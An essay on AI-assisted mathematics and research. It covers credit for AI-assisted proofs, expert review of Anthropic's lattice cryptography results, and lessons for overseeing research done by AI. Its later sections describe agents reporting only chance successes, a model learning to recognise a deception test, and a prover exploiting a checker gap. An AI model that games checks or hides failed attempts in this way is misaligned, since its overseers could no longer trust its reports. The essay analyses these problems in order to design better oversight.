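Every institution in the table requires authors to disclose AI help, but readers can seldom tell from a finished proof whether the authors had any. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes three groups that published very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture, a statement about probability, at almost the same time. Two disclosed that AI had found the proof. The third may have worked without AI, but the proof alone doesn't show whether it did.

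Acuaviva and Acuaviva warn that giving less credit for AI-assisted work will reward people who hide it. Suppose a theorem is worth 10 points to a job applicant who found it alone, but only 4 if AI helped. An applicant who hides the help has a 10% chance of being caught and losing 20 points. On average, hiding it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points, 3 more than disclosing it. Disclosure would be the better choice if disclosed work were worth 8 points, or if the chance of being caught rose to 25%, which would reduce the average value of hiding the help to 2.5 points.

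The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the two ways to make disclosure worthwhile. Detection is hard, so Acuaviva and Acuaviva prefer to raise the credit. They would still require authors to disclose how they found a theorem, but would judge it by its correctness, novelty, significance and clarity alone. They add that a penalty could make researchers keep their best ideas away from AI, for fear of "losing" a result if the model made the decisive step.

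Litt argues that papers and theorems are now "mispriced", because a person can have a model choose conjectures, solve them and check the answers, producing several short papers a day without learning anything. If these papers earn full credit, the best career strategy is to play what he calls a "slot machine for conjectures". Raising the credit for AI-assisted theorems would therefore encourage disclosure but could also increase the number of such papers.

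A hiring committee could avoid much of this conflict by asking candidates to explain their theorems and answer questions in person. Candidates who understood their results would have little reason to hide AI help, and those who had collected proofs without understanding them would gain little. This would take more time than counting papers, and arXiv could not do it for the 40,000 submissions it receives in a month.

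Early-career mathematicians have the most at stake in how credit is given. Acuaviva and Acuaviva note that one or two results can decide whether someone at this stage gets a job, a fellowship or a grant, so they have more to lose by disclosing AI help than a professor with a permanent post. The Leiden working group worries about those who can't afford the best models or who object to the companies that make them. If employers simply count results, these people will fall behind colleagues who use AI heavily.

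Newcomers may also lose the conversations from which they learn a subject. Several colleagues have told Litt that they no longer discuss unfinished work, because a model may soon be able to reconstruct a whole paper from a few key ideas. Buckmaster and Thom's complaints about OpenAI are unlikely to have reassured them. Thurston learned which theorems to trust by asking people, and students today have fewer ways to do that if experts keep their ideas to themselves until they publish.

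## What carries over to overseeing research done by AI

Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without having to decide whether Claude was honest or careful, because of a method they had developed over fifty years. In this method, an untrusted program searches for an answer, a small trusted program checks it, and people decide what to ask and what the answer means. AI agents now also do research whose results no program can check, including research on making AI safer. Only parts of the method work for such research.

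### Untrusted search and trusted checking

The method works because a mistake by the search program only wastes time. If a SAT solver writes a bad certificate or a language model writes a bad Lean proof, the checker rejects it and the search goes on. It doesn't matter how often the program failed first, so Claude's 650 failed ideas about the zeta function are no reason to doubt the proof it eventually found.

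Before this kind of search, people must state exactly what would count as success. The answer has to contain everything the checker needs, so that nobody has to trust the search program. The checker must also be hard to fool, even for a program that has learned to look for its weaknesses. Lean's kernel had such weaknesses in 2026, but they were specific and its developers could fix them.

After the checker accepts an answer, people still have to confirm that it answers the question they meant and work out what follows from it. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had been listing its consequences for more than a century, but much harder for a theorem about the codes that protect internet traffic.

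### The lattice results of 30 November 2026

On that day Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with Lean proofs. An internal research version of Claude had found the results. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, three of the papers support the security of lattice systems. The fourth describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to withstand such computers. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM.

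These systems hide a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is a = 4 and b = 7, and we keep only remainders after dividing by 13. Then 3a − 5b gives 3 and 5a + 3b gives 2, and anyone who knows these results can solve for a and b. If we add a small error to each result and publish 4 and 1 instead, solving the equations gives the wrong answer, a = 7 and b = 6. With two unknowns, an attacker could test all 169 pairs against a few more equations and keep the pair that nearly fits them all. The weakest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding the secret amounts to finding the grid point closest to a given point in hundreds of dimensions.

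Our second equation reuses the numbers 3 and 5 from the first, in a different order and with one sign changed. ML-KEM does the same with blocks of 256 unknowns, so it needs only 256 numbers to describe a block of equations, instead of 65,536. This makes the system faster, but the regular structure might also help an attacker, and the new algorithm exploits it.

The new theorem concerns how the number of steps in an attack grows as the blocks get larger. In an invented example, an older attack on a block of n unknowns takes 2ⁿ steps, and the new one takes 2 to the power 100 × (log₂ n)². The new attack is far slower for blocks of 256 (2^6,400 steps against 2^256) but far faster for blocks of 32,768 (2^22,500 steps against 2^32,768). But the designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep each block at 256 and add more blocks to increase security. The number of steps in the new attack also rises steeply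 with the number of blocks.

Lean can confirm a theorem about growth like this, but it can't determine whether a bank should change its software. Richard DeMillo adds, in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), that a formal proof can be correct without matching every claim in the published papers. He links to a document in Anthropic's own repository about such differences.

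### What the experts had to judge

Two weeks before publication, Anthropic shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers who serve in a personal capacity. The panel concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation against the two standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. Even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions.

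CIRG's members used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost. The figure that mattered most to users came from this expert calculation, not from the theorem that Lean had checked. Here the margin is wide enough that even a large mistake would not matter. If the members had overestimated the cost by a factor of a billion, it would still be about 2^970 instead of 2^1,000. With a narrower margin, people would have had good reason to ask how CIRG had checked the models' work.

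CIRG thought the attack was likely to be improved in the near future, but did not know whether improvements would make the standards easier to break. Before he had seen the paper, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that structured lattice problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He expected people to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. After the paper appeared, he added that the effect on real systems might depend strongly on whether anyone could reduce the resources needed to handle more blocks, as Tsai (2026) records in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

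Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda argued that the result should increase confidence, because AI companies were evidently looking for attacks on these standards and "this is the best they found".

Valsorda's argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how hard the companies looked. CIRG reasoned the same way about unstructured lattices, treating Anthropic's failure to find a better attack as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. It also asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had put into each. Readers can check a proof without such a list, but they need one to judge whether a code is safe, because the main evidence for safety is that capable people and programs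 have tried to break the code and failed.

The advice to users was more consistent than it sounded. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) told people who already used the standards to do nothing for now, because they were more likely to cause harm by changing keys in a hurry. Two days later NIST (2026), the US agency that issues the standards, said it remained confident in them and urged organisations to move to them from older systems faster. CIRG also favoured continuing the move. It recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining systems based on different mathematics, so that one breakthrough would not break them all.

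The proof could not help anyone while it was private. Rumours circulated for two weeks, including false ones that the older RSA system had been broken. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) stresses that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break a system built on it, but until 30 November outsiders could not tell which had happened. They were still better off than readers of an advisory that the US National Security Agency issued that week. It urged an immediate move to the new standards, and Valsorda had to infer from its wording that some widely used older codes were probably broken or weaker than people had thought.

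### When failed attempts matter

The experts on lattices at least started from a theorem. Most research ends in a measurement or a recommendation, and how far to trust it depends on how many attempts came first. Suppose an agent tests 60 ways of making a chatbot more truthful, none of which works, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement. The chance that at least one appears to work is about 95%. If the agent reports only a test that appeared to work, it can describe that test accurately in every detail and still reach the wrong conclusion.

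Rerunning the agent's code may not expose the mistake, because if the program makes the same random choices, it will reproduce the same lucky result. A reviewer needs either a record of the other 59 tests or a new test on fresh data.

Few systems supply such records. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate research, most of them in computing. The developers of 20 had released code, but only nine had released what a reviewer would need to reproduce a run, either the logs or the seeds that fix a program's random choices. Nine had reported a method for checking that a result was new. These figures are rough, since the people classifying the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about whether code was available.

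Ding and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence that can substitute for a proof. Formal verifiers come first, followed by software tests and physical measurements, with human judgement and a model's own assessment near the bottom. Nine of the 24 systems were supposed to feed their results back into their next experiments without human help. Seven of these only reran their own tests, and the developers of an eighth claimed validation without an outside check. The only one with outside validation built into the loop predates language-model agents.

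Physical measurements can mislead too. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them.

When there is no automatic checker, people usually do the checking, and their time is limited. Gusev and Bernal Neira, whose agents produced in a few weeks work that would take months to review, cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The figure doesn't show whether the other 54% check too little or have work that needs less checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira worry more that journals assume an author has checked a paper before referees see it. If one person's agents write more than that person can read, the referees are the first to check the work.

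### Alignment research with and without a score

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, is a useful comparison because only some of it has a measurable goal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

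Here a test score was used to check the work, as a kernel is used to check a formal proof. The result is strong evidence that agents can do useful safety research when somebody has already worked out how to measure the problem. But a test score is easier to fool than a kernel. For example, a model could score better on a test of deception by learning to recognise the test, without becoming more honest elsewhere.

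Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) studied a task without such a score in *TASTE*. Models had to choose between the two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs, and the researchers compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people.

Sixty per cent of 92 pairs is about 55. Guessing at random would get 46 on average, and 55 or more about 4% of the time. Since this was the highest of several scores, luck may explain part of it. Sarah Wang's rerun in November gives this some support. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below chance may be no different from a score at chance. Still, there was no sign that newer models had improved at this task, though models had become much better at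 proving theorems over the same few months.

The human score of 77% also means that a person would disagree with the labels on about 21 of the 92 pairs, so the labels are a much less certain standard than a kernel's verdict. The two studies also tested different abilities. Chen and colleagues' agents could try an idea and measure the result, while the models in *TASTE* had to judge an idea in advance. Gowers made a similar distinction in mathematics when he said that models lacked a "nose" for which unfinished approaches were worth pursuing.

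Companies have better grounds for letting AI agents work on a problem with measurable results than for letting them choose which problems to work on. People can catch a bad proof by running it through Lean, but a poor choice of research direction may go unnoticed for years because nobody sees what work on the rejected proposal would have found.

### Can more research be made checkable?

One response is to put more of science into a form that a checker can verify. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, is optimistic about this, partly because of a robot called Adam that he and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in a logical language, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each. It also kept machine-readable records, so people could trace a conclusion to the experiments behind it. King wants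 future AI scientists to keep complete records of this kind.

King also argues that "nature is honest", meaning that an experiment is not trying to deceive the scientist. This is a good reason to prefer an experiment to a model's opinion. But an agent can still choose which experiments to report, so the records have to include the failures, and the agent must not be able to edit the records.

Formal proof is spreading beyond pure mathematics. Google DeepMind's website *Formal Papers* shows statements from mathematics and computer science papers beside Lean versions written by AI. Its developers warn that people still have to check that the two match.

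In engineering and the sciences, people can also prove things about a formal model of the world. Under a simple model, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that slows by 5 metres per second every second stops within 40 metres. Lean could check that proof. If a wet road halves the braking, the car needs 80 metres, even though the proof is correct. Formal models let a reviewer stop checking the calculation and concentrate on whether the assumptions fit the road, which still requires someone to take measurements there.

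Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more doubtful about generalising from tasks with a checker. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the theorems of 2026 are a misleading sample of research, because mathematics is the field where success is easiest to verify. The results from *TASTE* fit this view, though they come from only 92 pairs of proposals, a small basis for a claim about research in general.

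An older example shows why some questions are hard to make checkable in advance. DeMillo and Lipton recall that Euler's formula, which the four colour proof uses for maps, was originally a claim about solids with flat faces. A cube obeys it, since 8 corners − 12 edges + 6 faces = 2. But a square picture frame with diagonal joints at its corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a century before they had a precise definition of the solids Euler meant, so a program given an early definition would have been checking the wrong claim.

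DeMillo and Lipton take this as a reason to distrust formal specifications. It is also a reason to use AI to look for counterexamples to them, since anyone can check one like the picture frame by counting. People would still have to decide whether to give up the claim or change the definition.

So the two views are largely compatible. Researchers should make more steps checkable, because each one frees people to examine the rest of the work. People still have to choose the question, decide whether a measurement captures what they care about, and judge whether the result matters. *TASTE* suggests that these are also the tasks for which models' judgement is hardest to rely on.

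### What a checker rewards

A kernel applies the same test to a clear proof and an obscure one. If developers reward a model only when the checker accepts its work, the training does not encourage clarity. DeepSeek's small prover learned to exploit a gap in the checks on its proofs. Closing such gaps makes the proofs correct but no easier to read.

DeMillo and Lipton complain that a verified proof gives readers a single bit of information, verified or not. That bit was valuable for the Riemann hypothesis because thousands of results depended on it. In the lattice case, CIRG also had to work out how much computing the attack would require against particular standards and whether the attack was likely to improve, so its members had to understand the algorithm. If Anthropic had published only a long, unexplained Lean proof, CIRG could have confirmed how the required computing grows and still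 found it very hard to advise anyone.

Developers who want to reward clarity directly could easily measure length, but length is a poor guide to clarity. The more readable version of the Riemann proof by Sernau's team is about four times as long as their shortest one. Another model could grade the explanations, but the check would then depend on a model's opinion, and a persuasive explanation might earn a high grade even if it did not match the proof.

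As a test, DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions. This test would not scale well, since OpenAI's 722 papers would take about 180 hours at 15 minutes each. But companies could use it for results that other people's decisions depend on. It would be fine for the speaker to have learned the whole argument from a model, as long as they could answer the questions.
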